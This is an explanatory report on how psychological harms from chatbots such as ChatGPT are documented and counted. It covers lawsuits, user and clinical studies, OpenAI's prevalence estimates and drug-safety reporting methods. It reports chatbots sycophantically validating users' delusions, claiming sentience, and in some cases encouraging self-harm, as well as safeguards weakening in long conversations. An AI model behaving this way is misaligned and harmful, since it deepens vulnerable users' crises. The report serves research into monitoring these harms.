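# Incident reporting for individual psychological harm from conversational AI

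## What is an incident report, and what counts as psychological harm from a chatbot?

An incident report is a written account of an event in which a product or system harmed someone, or nearly did. Someone who knows of the event sends the report to a body that can compare it with others and look for a pattern. Airlines, hospitals and drug companies have used such reports for decades, but psychological harm from chatbots is hard to fit into the older schemes. Psychological harm here means a lasting or serious worsening of a person's mental state, or the consequences of that worsening, such as a suicidal crisis, delusions or dependence. Most known cases have become public through relatives, journalists and lawsuits. It is an open question whether the operator (the company that makes a chatbot available) should also have to report them, and if so, to whom and in what form.

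### The case of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, meaning that the company offers it for any task and does not market it for treatment or companionship. Adam died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents had not known that he was suicidal. His father told a US Senate subcommittee that they "only found out by chance" about his conversations with ChatGPT. He said that they got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found months of conversations about suicide with a product they had thought was a study tool (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

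OpenAI had those conversations on its computers the whole time. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that the company's moderation software scored every message for risk and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 at more than 90% confidence. It also alleges that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, and that the software gave the last image he uploaded a score of zero. Even if these allegations are true, the scores don't show that any employee read the messages.

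Everyone else learned of the case on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after the death, when the parents sued in San Francisco. The information came from a court filing, which lawyers write to win a case.

OpenAI answered in November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), objected that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

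Both sides agree that Adam Raine died, that he had talked with ChatGPT about suicide, and that the transcripts exist. They dispute whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Their counts are compatible. Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and the same transcripts could easily also contain a hundred suggestions to get help. An incident report that included only one of these counts would mislead readers.

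No court has decided the point. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine suit with eleven others to be handled together, a procedural step that does not decide who is right. The plaintiffs got their lead lawyers only that August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

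### Complaints, reports, records and alerts

Matthew Raine testified that when OpenAI's systems flag a user for suicide risk, the company does not call the authorities or the parents, and does not report to regulators. His list combines acts that have different purposes, and much of the argument about reporting goes wrong by conflating them.

A complaint goes from a user or a relative to the company, and people outside the company may never hear of it. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong and blame the product, which a person in a suicidal crisis or a delusional state may be the least likely to do.

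A company usually reports to a regulator after the event, and the regulator has some power to ask questions or order changes. The report doesn't need to name the user, because the regulator wants to know about the product.

A public record of incidents is a register or database that anyone can search. For chatbots, newspapers and court dockets have partly served this purpose, but they include only cases that a family discovers and is willing to make public. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that neither her parents nor her therapist knew how ill she was. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her parents decided not to sue, and the case is public because her mother, Laura Reiley, is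 a journalist and wrote about it.

An alert to family or police concerns a person who may be in danger now, so it has to name that person and arrive in time. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that parents receive about their teenagers' use, and a planned feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified. Alerts to police are more contentious. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, allege that OpenAI officials overrode safety staff who wanted to refer a user's account to the authorities, but the company disputes this.

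Of these acts, an alert is most directly aimed at saving Adam Raine himself. A report to a regulator would have come too late for him but might have protected someone else. Many people who would hate a chatbot company calling the police about them might also accept an anonymous entry in a regulator's file.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the safety monitoring of medicines. The examples in the table are invented.

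| Term | Meaning | Example with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | A harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it | A user enters hospital with mania after a week of all-night conversations |
| Incident | An event that a given rule or database counts as harm, or as a near miss, involving an AI system | The same admission, under a rule that covers psychiatric harm |
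| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A chatbot praises a user's plan to stop taking psychiatric medication, and a sister talks the user out of it |
| Case report | A record of one adverse event in one person | A psychiatrist writes up that one admission, with dates, diagnosis and excerpts from the chat |
| Signal | A pattern in reports that suggests a possible new risk and calls for investigation | Several clinics describe similar delusions soon after the same model update |
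| Aggregate report | A periodic count or summary that describes no individual | An operator publishes each quarter how many conversations its software flagged for suicide risk |

The most important distinction is between an "adverse event" and an "incident". Whether something is an adverse event depends on what happened and in what order, while rule-makers each decide what counts as an incident. A hospital admission for mania can be an adverse event without being an incident if every rule in force covers only physical injury or property damage.

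OpenAI estimates, according to NPR, that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures what people type. It can't be read as a count of people who came to harm or of near misses, since many of those users would have been in crisis without any chatbot and some may have got help from one.

### The kinds of harm

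Reporting systems for medicines grade an adverse event by its outcome. An event is serious if it results in death, hospital admission or lasting disability, regardless of how the events leading up to it look. The same rule would be useful for chatbots, although its results can seem odd. A bland transcript followed by a death would be a serious adverse event, while a shocking transcript followed by no harm would be at most a near miss.

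Suicidal crisis and self-harm are the clearest cases. A death is serious, and so is an attempt that leads to a hospital stay or lasting injury. A user who types a suicidal thought but is safe the next day has not had a serious event in this sense, though a reporter may be unable to find out whether the user was safe.

Delusions are false beliefs that a person holds firmly against the evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, usually with little sleep and poor judgement. The two often occur together. A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes another man, with no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, who started with his son's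 school assignment and spent three weeks convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. He also had paranoia, insomnia and loss of appetite. Such an episode would count as serious if it led to admission to a psychiatric ward or a lasting illness. The paper mentions no admission for this man, so a form that recognised only the standard outcomes might grade his three weeks as minor. That seems wrong, and it suggests that a form for chatbots needs another test, such as whether the person could still work, sleep and look after themselves.

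Dependence and isolation fit the medical grading worst. The plaintiffs' petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order alleges that ChatGPT fostered "harmful psychological dependency" through its memory of personal details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. Companion chatbots, which are designed for or capable of a continuing social relationship with the user, raise the same concern more directly. But heavy use is not in itself a harm, and dependence seldom leads to hospitalization. Dependence becomes serious when it disables the user, that is, when they drop out of school or work, break off nearly all human contact for months, or fall into a crisis once the chatbot changes or disappears.

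An eating disorder that gets worse during chatbot use is serious if it leads to admission for malnutrition, lasting physical damage or death. The harm builds up over weeks, so there may be no single event to report. It can also be recorded under another category. OpenAI's early behaviour guidelines for ChatGPT, which Edelson PC reproduces in the complaint, listed eating disorders under self-harm together with suicide. That grouping may work for deciding which requests to refuse, but in a reporting form it would hide a separate illness, with its own warning signs, in a larger count.

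### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some clinicians call the delusional cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. Olisaeloka and colleagues use the label because it is now widely used, but they call it provisional and note that it is not a formal diagnosis. In the available accounts, delusions are common but hallucinations and disordered thinking are much rarer, so the label implies a wider range of symptoms than most cases show.

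The other problem with the label, especially in the variant "AI-induced psychosis", is that it implies the chatbot caused the illness before anyone has investigated. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a published case report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In the chat log, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant. An illness that is already starting may also drive a person to talk to a chatbot all night, which then makes the illness worse.

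The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a replacement, the "digital adverse event", which it defines as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychopathological, that is "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system, particularly conversational AI. It classifies these events by the kind of experience, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. Under this definition, a reporter could record a case without taking a position on its cause, and emotional dependence, social withdrawal and overreliance on what the chatbot says would count as well as delusions. Clinical records give some support for the wider scope. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes in which suicidality and self-harm, as well as delusions, were among the most common harms in 38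 patients.

The new term also has weaknesses. "Digital system" could include social media and video games. "Temporally associated" needs a time limit, or a breakdown a year after the last conversation would qualify. The axis for the presumed mechanism encourages reporters to guess at the cause, which is better left to whoever assesses the report later. The older term "adverse event" is mostly sufficient for reporting, provided that the form specifies which product and which kinds of harm it covers. The form can still include "AI psychosis" as the words a relative or a doctor used.

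### What a reporter needs to notice

A reporter does not have to prove how a chatbot contributed to the harm, but knowing something about the suspected mechanisms helps them decide what to record before the information is lost.

One way a chatbot can cause harm is by agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and a known side effect is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user says. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than other people did. Chatbots also make up plausible falsehoods, which a user can take as new evidence for a delusion. An incident report should therefore record the order of events, including who first raised the belief, whether the chatbot ever challenged it, and what the chatbot added.

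The length of a conversation also matters. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family's lawyers cite test results that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. By their reading, GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100% on a test for self-harm instructions when asked one question at a time, but 73.5% when the test ran over several turns. A single screenshot can therefore make a chatbot's behaviour look better or worse than it was. Investigators learn more from the dates, hours of use per day, time of night, model version and whether the memory feature was on, together with the person's sleep, medication and earlier diagnoses.

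A chatbot can also fail to make a crisis referral, which is a message directing the user to a suicide or crisis service. If a form recorded referrals only with a yes-or-no box, Sophie Rottenberg's case would look like one in which the safeguard worked, because ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her. NPR could not establish whether she ever contacted the line, and Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to a trained human. The form has to record what the chatbot wrote next and whether anyone reached the user.

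## What do the cases and counts gathered so far show?

Researchers studying how often chatbots harm people have had to use records that others made for other purposes: forms on a support group's website, exported conversations, news stories, psychiatrists' notes and the output of a company's detection software. Together these records leave little doubt that serious adverse events occur. They don't show how often, mainly because most lack a denominator, the number of users or conversations needed to turn a count of harms into a rate.

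### What users and relatives report

The Human Line Project is a support group in Montreal for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. They can describe what happened through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses submitted between August 2025 and February 2026, after the group had removed identifying details. The researchers discarded 52 of the 237 responses because they were duplicates, were empty or had too little detail to use. Of the remaining 185, 95 came from the users themselves and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. These accounts resemble what drug regulators call spontaneous reports, which are case reports that patients, relatives, clinicians or companies send in unprompted.

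Pairs of raters with clinical experience read and coded each account. They found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts, and 50 of those 102 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. The consequences described included a hospital admission in 39 accounts, a lost job in 31 and the breakdown of a relationship in 61. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

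How far to trust these numbers depends partly on whether two people would code the same account the same way. On delusions, the raters agreed 70.8% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Morrin and colleagues also give Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the raters did no better than chance, and 1 means they always agreed. For delusions it was 0.52, which implies they would have agreed on about 39% of the accounts by chance. A third rater settled the disagreements. Short accounts written months later often don't say how firmly the person held a belief, and without that a clinician can't easily tell a delusion from an odd idea.

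The raters agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide (kappa 1.00) but much less on whether the episode was the person's first mental illness (kappa 0.35). They classified 83 accounts as a first illness. That count would be important to the argument that chatbots make healthy people ill, but it is among the least reliable in the study.

Users and relatives also described different things.

| Feature described | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
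|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Relatives can notice when someone withdraws from the family, and users know what the conversations contained. Loss of insight means that a person no longer recognises that they are ill, so users understandably seldom report it about themselves. Morrin and colleagues note that relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases. The wording of the form probably matters too. For example, relatives answered a direct question about isolation but no question about earlier diagnoses, so the study's overall figure of 32% with a previous psychiatric diagnosis is too low. Among users writing about themselves, it was 55%.

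This comparison may be more useful for a future reporting scheme than any of the totals. Users' own reports alone would miss many of the people who were least aware of being ill, and reports from families would include little about what the chatbot wrote.

The accounts can't show how common these harms are, because people who came to no harm had no reason to fill in the form. Nobody checked the accounts against medical records. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary signal detection, which seems right. One of the paper's authors, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project, and two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

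### Inside the conversations

Relatives' accounts do not establish what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, some through a survey and some through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

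The researchers read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes for things that users and chatbots did, then cut the list to 28. The codes cover flattery and agreement, romantic or friendly attachment, talk of self-harm or violence, delusional content, and statements about the user's mental health. There were too many messages to check by hand against every code, so the researchers used one of Google's Gemini models. For each code, the model processed a message along with the three before it and scored the match from 0 to 10. The researchers usually required a score of 7 to count a match, but required a 9 for the codes about harm.

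They then checked 560 of these decisions by hand. The model's agreement with the majority of human raters had a kappa of 0.57, not much worse than the 0.61 among the humans (a slightly different statistic, for three raters). Agreement was poor on some codes. The model's kappa was only 0.08, close to chance, on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, so the rate for that code is too unreliable to use.

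By this method, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to users or users' ideas in 37.5%. The paper reports an overall sycophancy rate of more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. One of the six codes behind that rate is the "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to show understanding, as counsellors routinely do. The rate for grand significance is therefore better evidence of a problem.

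Because the subject is sensitive, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After the confirmed suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%, or roughly seven cases, which is too few to support a general failure rate. The paper gives two inconsistent figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts.

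After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as it was after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to turn romantic. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they can't say whether chatbots behave differently with people who stay well. Perhaps chatbots make grand claims to most people who talk with them about consciousness for months, and only a few of those people become ill. The logs also contain no diagnoses and seldom include a person's full history of chatbot use.

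Logs record the order of events, which the other sources mostly don't. Journalists had also investigated several participants' cases and corroborated the events. Moore and colleagues think that companies hold many more such cases, and want the companies to share anonymised adverse event data with researchers and health authorities.

### Cases in the news

Most readers have seen the evidence only as newspaper stories. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for articles in English or French that linked a specific person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 different cases. The search went back to November 2022, but every article they kept appeared between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026.

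Suicide was the outcome in 35 (57%) of the 61 articles for which an outcome could be coded, and psychiatric hospitalization in 12. These figures count articles rather than people, so a death covered by five newspapers is counted five times. The paper's abstract calls the 61 articles "cases", but there were only 36 cases, and the article counts don't show how many of those 36 people died.

The same caution applies to comparisons by age. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 concerned a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Reporters are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a teenager's recovery, and lawsuits bring deaths to their attention. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

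The sourcing was thin by medical standards. More than half of the 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, 8 on the family's testimony and 7 on a legal complaint. Only one relied on police or medical documents. In 38 of the 71 articles, it was unclear whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only 4 mentioned any other possible explanation for the harm. Journalists were somewhat careful with their wording. They usually used "alleged", and only 5 articles stated that the chatbot had "caused" the harm.

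The search terms included suicide, psychosis, delusion and hospitalization but no word for dependence, so the search would probably have missed a story about a man who lost his job because he could not stop talking to a companion chatbot. Chung and colleagues say that they studied media coverage and did not verify the events. The review works well as a study of coverage, and it shows how little a regulator could learn from the press about a person's diagnosis, treatment or earlier health.

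### Psychiatric records

Hospital notes fill some of these gaps because a clinician has examined the patient and usually has no stake in a lawsuit. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the Danish review that Olisaeloka and colleagues cite, covers the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants.

The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty ChatGPT-generated misspellings of these words in the 10.7 million clinical notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with these services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers separately read each note for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, then discussed the cases they disagreed on.

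The researchers judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm. Delusions were the most common, with 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm with 6 and eating disorders with 5. Each remaining category, including mania, had fewer than 5 patients, and the researchers withheld the exact numbers to keep patients from being identified. They also found 32 patients whose notes described uses that might help their mental health, such as learning about an illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 patients had used chatbots for practical tasks.

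The counts of 38 and 32 are not a reliable comparison of how often chatbots hurt and help patients, because clinicians write down what worries them, and a patient who gets useful advice from a chatbot may never mention it. The definition of harm was also broad. It included patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, but people with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their day without the technology making them ill.

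In other respects the search surely missed cases. Notes mentioned a chatbot for only about one patient in 430, although the patients' median age was 27 and ChatGPT had been available for most of the period. Nobody asked patients about chatbots systematically, and the search would not have found a note that mentioned "AI" or a product such as Replika but used neither search term. The study also ended in June 2025, before most of the press coverage. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the number of entries describing potentially harmful use rose clearly over time, but more use, more harm or more attentive clinicians would each produce a rise.

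An American preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, dealt with definition more carefully. It describes a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis" and that 17 had used AI with neutral results. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked with a chatbot. A count of harms that used a looser definition could easily have included them.

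Among the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 61% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. The raters concluded that in most cases the chatbot had amplified an existing condition by reinforcing distorted ideas. This clinical judgement is plausible, but the raters based it on notes, which can't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

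### What OpenAI counts

All the studies so far start from people someone had already noticed, whereas OpenAI can start from everyone who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the source of the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning, also estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one of these groups, so the percentages can't be added up.

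ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. On that basis, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two percentages into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave more than 900 million users, and in July AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported more than 1 billion. By November there were 1.2 billion a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with one of the company's product leads. At the same rates, 1.2 billion users would mean 1.8 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. The rates may differ now, because OpenAI has changed its models since October 2025 and its users may have changed too.

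To get the percentages, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and the company then estimated how much of its real traffic matched them. The post gives shares of both users and messages, but the two don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the figure for users (0.15%) covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit ones.

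A system that looks for something so rare will produce many false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, then in a population of a million it will find 99 of the 100 people who have the disease. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is sick.

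OpenAI doesn't say how many of its own system's flags are correct or how many cases the system misses, so the 1.2 million could be well off in either direction. In the chat-log study, researchers rejected 15% of the messages that a model had flagged as suicidal and 38% of those it had flagged as violent. Those messages came from people in serious trouble, whose logs should contain real cases much more often than ordinary traffic does. People can't easily check the flags one by one, either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

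OpenAI hasn't published how many of these users later harmed themselves, went into hospital or felt better. It also gives no comparison with the same people before they used ChatGPT, or with similar people who don't use it.

Few other figures are available for comparison with these estimates. The February update contained a new user total but no new rates, and OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the first ones because its tools would change. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that the company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. According to Moore and colleagues, Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", but this category covers emotional support, advice and companionship, most of which is presumably harmless.

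### Why the counts differ so much

| Source | What the count covers | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrin and colleagues | Accounts of harm sent to a support group | 185 | None |
| Moore and colleagues | People who shared their logs | 19 | None for people; 391,562 messages for the message rates |
| Chung and colleagues | Cases in news articles | 36 | None |
| Danish records | Patients whose notes suggest possible harm | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients, whether or not they used a chatbot |
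| OpenAI | Users showing signs of suicidal planning in one week | About 1.2 million | About 800 million weekly users |

OpenAI's number is more than 30,000 times the number of cases in the news, mostly because the two measure different things. OpenAI's estimate includes anyone who typed certain words. A case became one of the 36 in the news only if a person came to serious harm, someone connected the harm with a chatbot and told a lawyer or a reporter, and a news outlet published the story. Each of these steps excludes many people, and nobody knows how many. Hospital records include only people who saw a clinician, and only 55 of the 185 accounts in the Human Line Project data mention seeing a health professional.

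The count can also depend on what a source treats as one incident. An entry in an AI incident database may stand for one person or for a whole study. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), for example, records the entire Danish study as one incident.

Adding the small counts together is also unsafe, because the same person could be in three of these collections. The Human Line Project supplied both the written accounts and some of the chat logs, and some of the people who gave Moore and colleagues their logs had already appeared in the press.

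Only OpenAI's figures are percentages of chatbot users. The Danish study's 38 cases among 53,974 patients come to 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's percentage for possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The Danish figure covers almost three years of notes about people already in psychiatric care and includes eating disorders and self-harm, while OpenAI's covers a single week of messages from the general public. The Danish figure is also not a rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot.

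Calculating a useful rate would require hospital records of outcomes and company usage data for the same group of people, as well as a baseline. Among a billion users, many will attempt suicide or become psychotic in any given year after using a chatbot, simply because so many people use one. None of these sources can show whether that number is higher than would otherwise be expected.

Several of the sources point towards GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. It accounts for 81% of the chats in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, although they could not identify the model for nine of the 19 people. Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after its release in May 2024. In the Human Line Project data, the harm began mostly between April and September 2025, and in that April OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. This looks like a warning sign about GPT-4o,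 but the model was also very widely used, and in April 2025 ChatGPT also gained a memory that carried over between chats. To tell whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models or just more popular, an investigator would need to know how many people had long conversations with each model in each month, which OpenAI is in a position to count.

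## How does reporting of side effects work for medicines?

Drug regulators also seldom know how many people took a medicine and stayed well. They receive millions of accounts of harm and have to decide whether to warn anyone without that denominator. Collecting and studying adverse events from medicines already on sale is called pharmacovigilance. Much of it relies on spontaneous reports like the accounts that relatives sent to the Human Line Project. Unlike with those accounts, drug companies have a legal duty to pass the reports on, and everyone uses roughly the same format.

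### From one patient to a new label

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman starts a new migraine medicine. Three weeks later she has suicidal thoughts for the first time and is admitted to hospital. Her husband suspects that the medicine caused them.

In the UK, patients, the public and health professionals can report side effects to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through the Yellow Card scheme. According to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, they need only suspect that a medicine caused the reaction and don't have to prove it. For older medicines, the agency asks for reports of all serious suspected reactions, even well-known ones. For new medicines under additional monitoring, which have a black triangle in their leaflets, it asks for reports of every suspected reaction.

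The company that sells the medicine has no choice. The US rule, eCFR's *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". A company that receives the husband's account can't leave it out because it blames the migraine. In the EU, companies and national authorities must both send in suspected serious reactions from anywhere in the world, as well as non-serious ones from within Europe, according to EMA's *EudraVigilance*. (EMA is the European Medicines Agency.)

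A valid case report has four minimum elements: an adverse event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. These come from an international standard, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. "Identifiable" means only that there is enough information to show that a real person exists, and for a patient, an age, sex or initials will do. "Twenty patients had suicidal thoughts" is not a valid report until someone can tell the patients apart, and a company that receives one like it should try to get the missing details. The husband's account has all four elements.

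Someone at the company then decides whether the event is serious. The US rule counts death, an immediate risk of death, hospital admission, lasting disability and birth defects. It defines disability as a substantial disruption of a person's ability to conduct normal life. Reviewers can also use medical judgement to count other events that endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes, and one of the rule's examples is drug dependency. A reviewer who applied these definitions to chatbots might be able to count severe dependence, or three weeks of delusions that didn't lead to hospital admission.

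The woman's case is serious because of her hospital admission. It is also unexpected if the medicine's current label doesn't mention suicidal thoughts. A label that mentions only low mood isn't enough, because suicidal thoughts are more severe and more specific. Under the international standard, a death counts as unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal.

Companies must report an event within 15 calendar days if it is both serious and unexpected. The 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four elements of a valid report. In the US, companies send their other reports every quarter for the first three years after the drug is approved, and then once a year. The EU gives companies 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report others.

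The husband may have written that his wife "kept saying we would be better off without her". The company should keep his words, but a search for suicidal thoughts would miss them. So someone also chooses a standard term, here "suicidal ideation". The term comes from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), the standard vocabulary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators use.

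The report then enters a database. In the US this is the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced separate systems for drugs and vaccines in March 2026, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. In the UK, staff check that a Yellow Card has the minimum details before anyone analyses it, according to MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance*. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, held 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, because each update on a patient is a new report. If the hospital doctor also reports the woman's admission, staff have to recognise that the two reports describe one event.

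Few reports lead to any visible action. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, some of which came from national authorities. The committee recommended changing the product information for 26 of them and found routine monitoring sufficient for 12. Almost all the rest were still open at the end of the year. One 2025 signal, about the antipsychotic clozapine's known risk of a dangerous fall in white blood cells, led to new product information and a letter to health professionals.

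That is about one label change for every 68,000 reports. The ratio makes the system look more wasteful than it is, because a single signal may draw on hundreds of reports, and reports that lead to no change can still reassure a regulator.

EMA also says that European patients and consumers submitted about 6% of the year's reports, a total that includes reports from outside Europe. They submitted nearly 18% of the reports about cases in Europe.

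### How regulators find a signal

Nobody can read 1.7 million reports in search of a pattern. Regulators use software to look for disproportionality, which means that a particular event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. Suppose that a small database contains these reports:

| | Reports of suicidal thoughts | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
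| All other products | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suicidal thoughts appear in 20 of the 200 reports on product A (10%) and in 100 of the 10,000 reports on all other products (1%). The proportional reporting ratio is 10% divided by 1%, which is 10. The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. The odds are 20 to 180 for product A and 100 to 9,900 for the other products, so the ratio is (20/180) / (100/9,900) = 11. The two ratios are close because suicidal thoughts appear in a fairly small share of both groups of reports.

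Small counts can produce large ratios by chance, so analysts also calculate a confidence interval. For the odds ratio, they take its natural logarithm and add and subtract 1.96 times the square root of (1/20 + 1/180 + 1/100 + 1/9,900). Converting the results back gives a 95% interval of about 6.7 to 18.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The interval doesn't account for bias in who chose to report. A common screening rule requires at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a statistical test. Product A would easily meet it.

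Neither ratio is a rate of harm, because the 200 is the number of reports, not the number of people who took product A. The same 20 reports would amount to one for every 500 users if 10,000 people had taken it, and one for every 500,000 if 10 million had. The number of people harmed is also unknown, because many never report. *Spontaneous adverse drug reactions reported in a thirteen-year pharmacovigilance program* gives both gaps as the reason that spontaneous reports can't be used to calculate incidence. The FDA attaches a similar warning to its public database.

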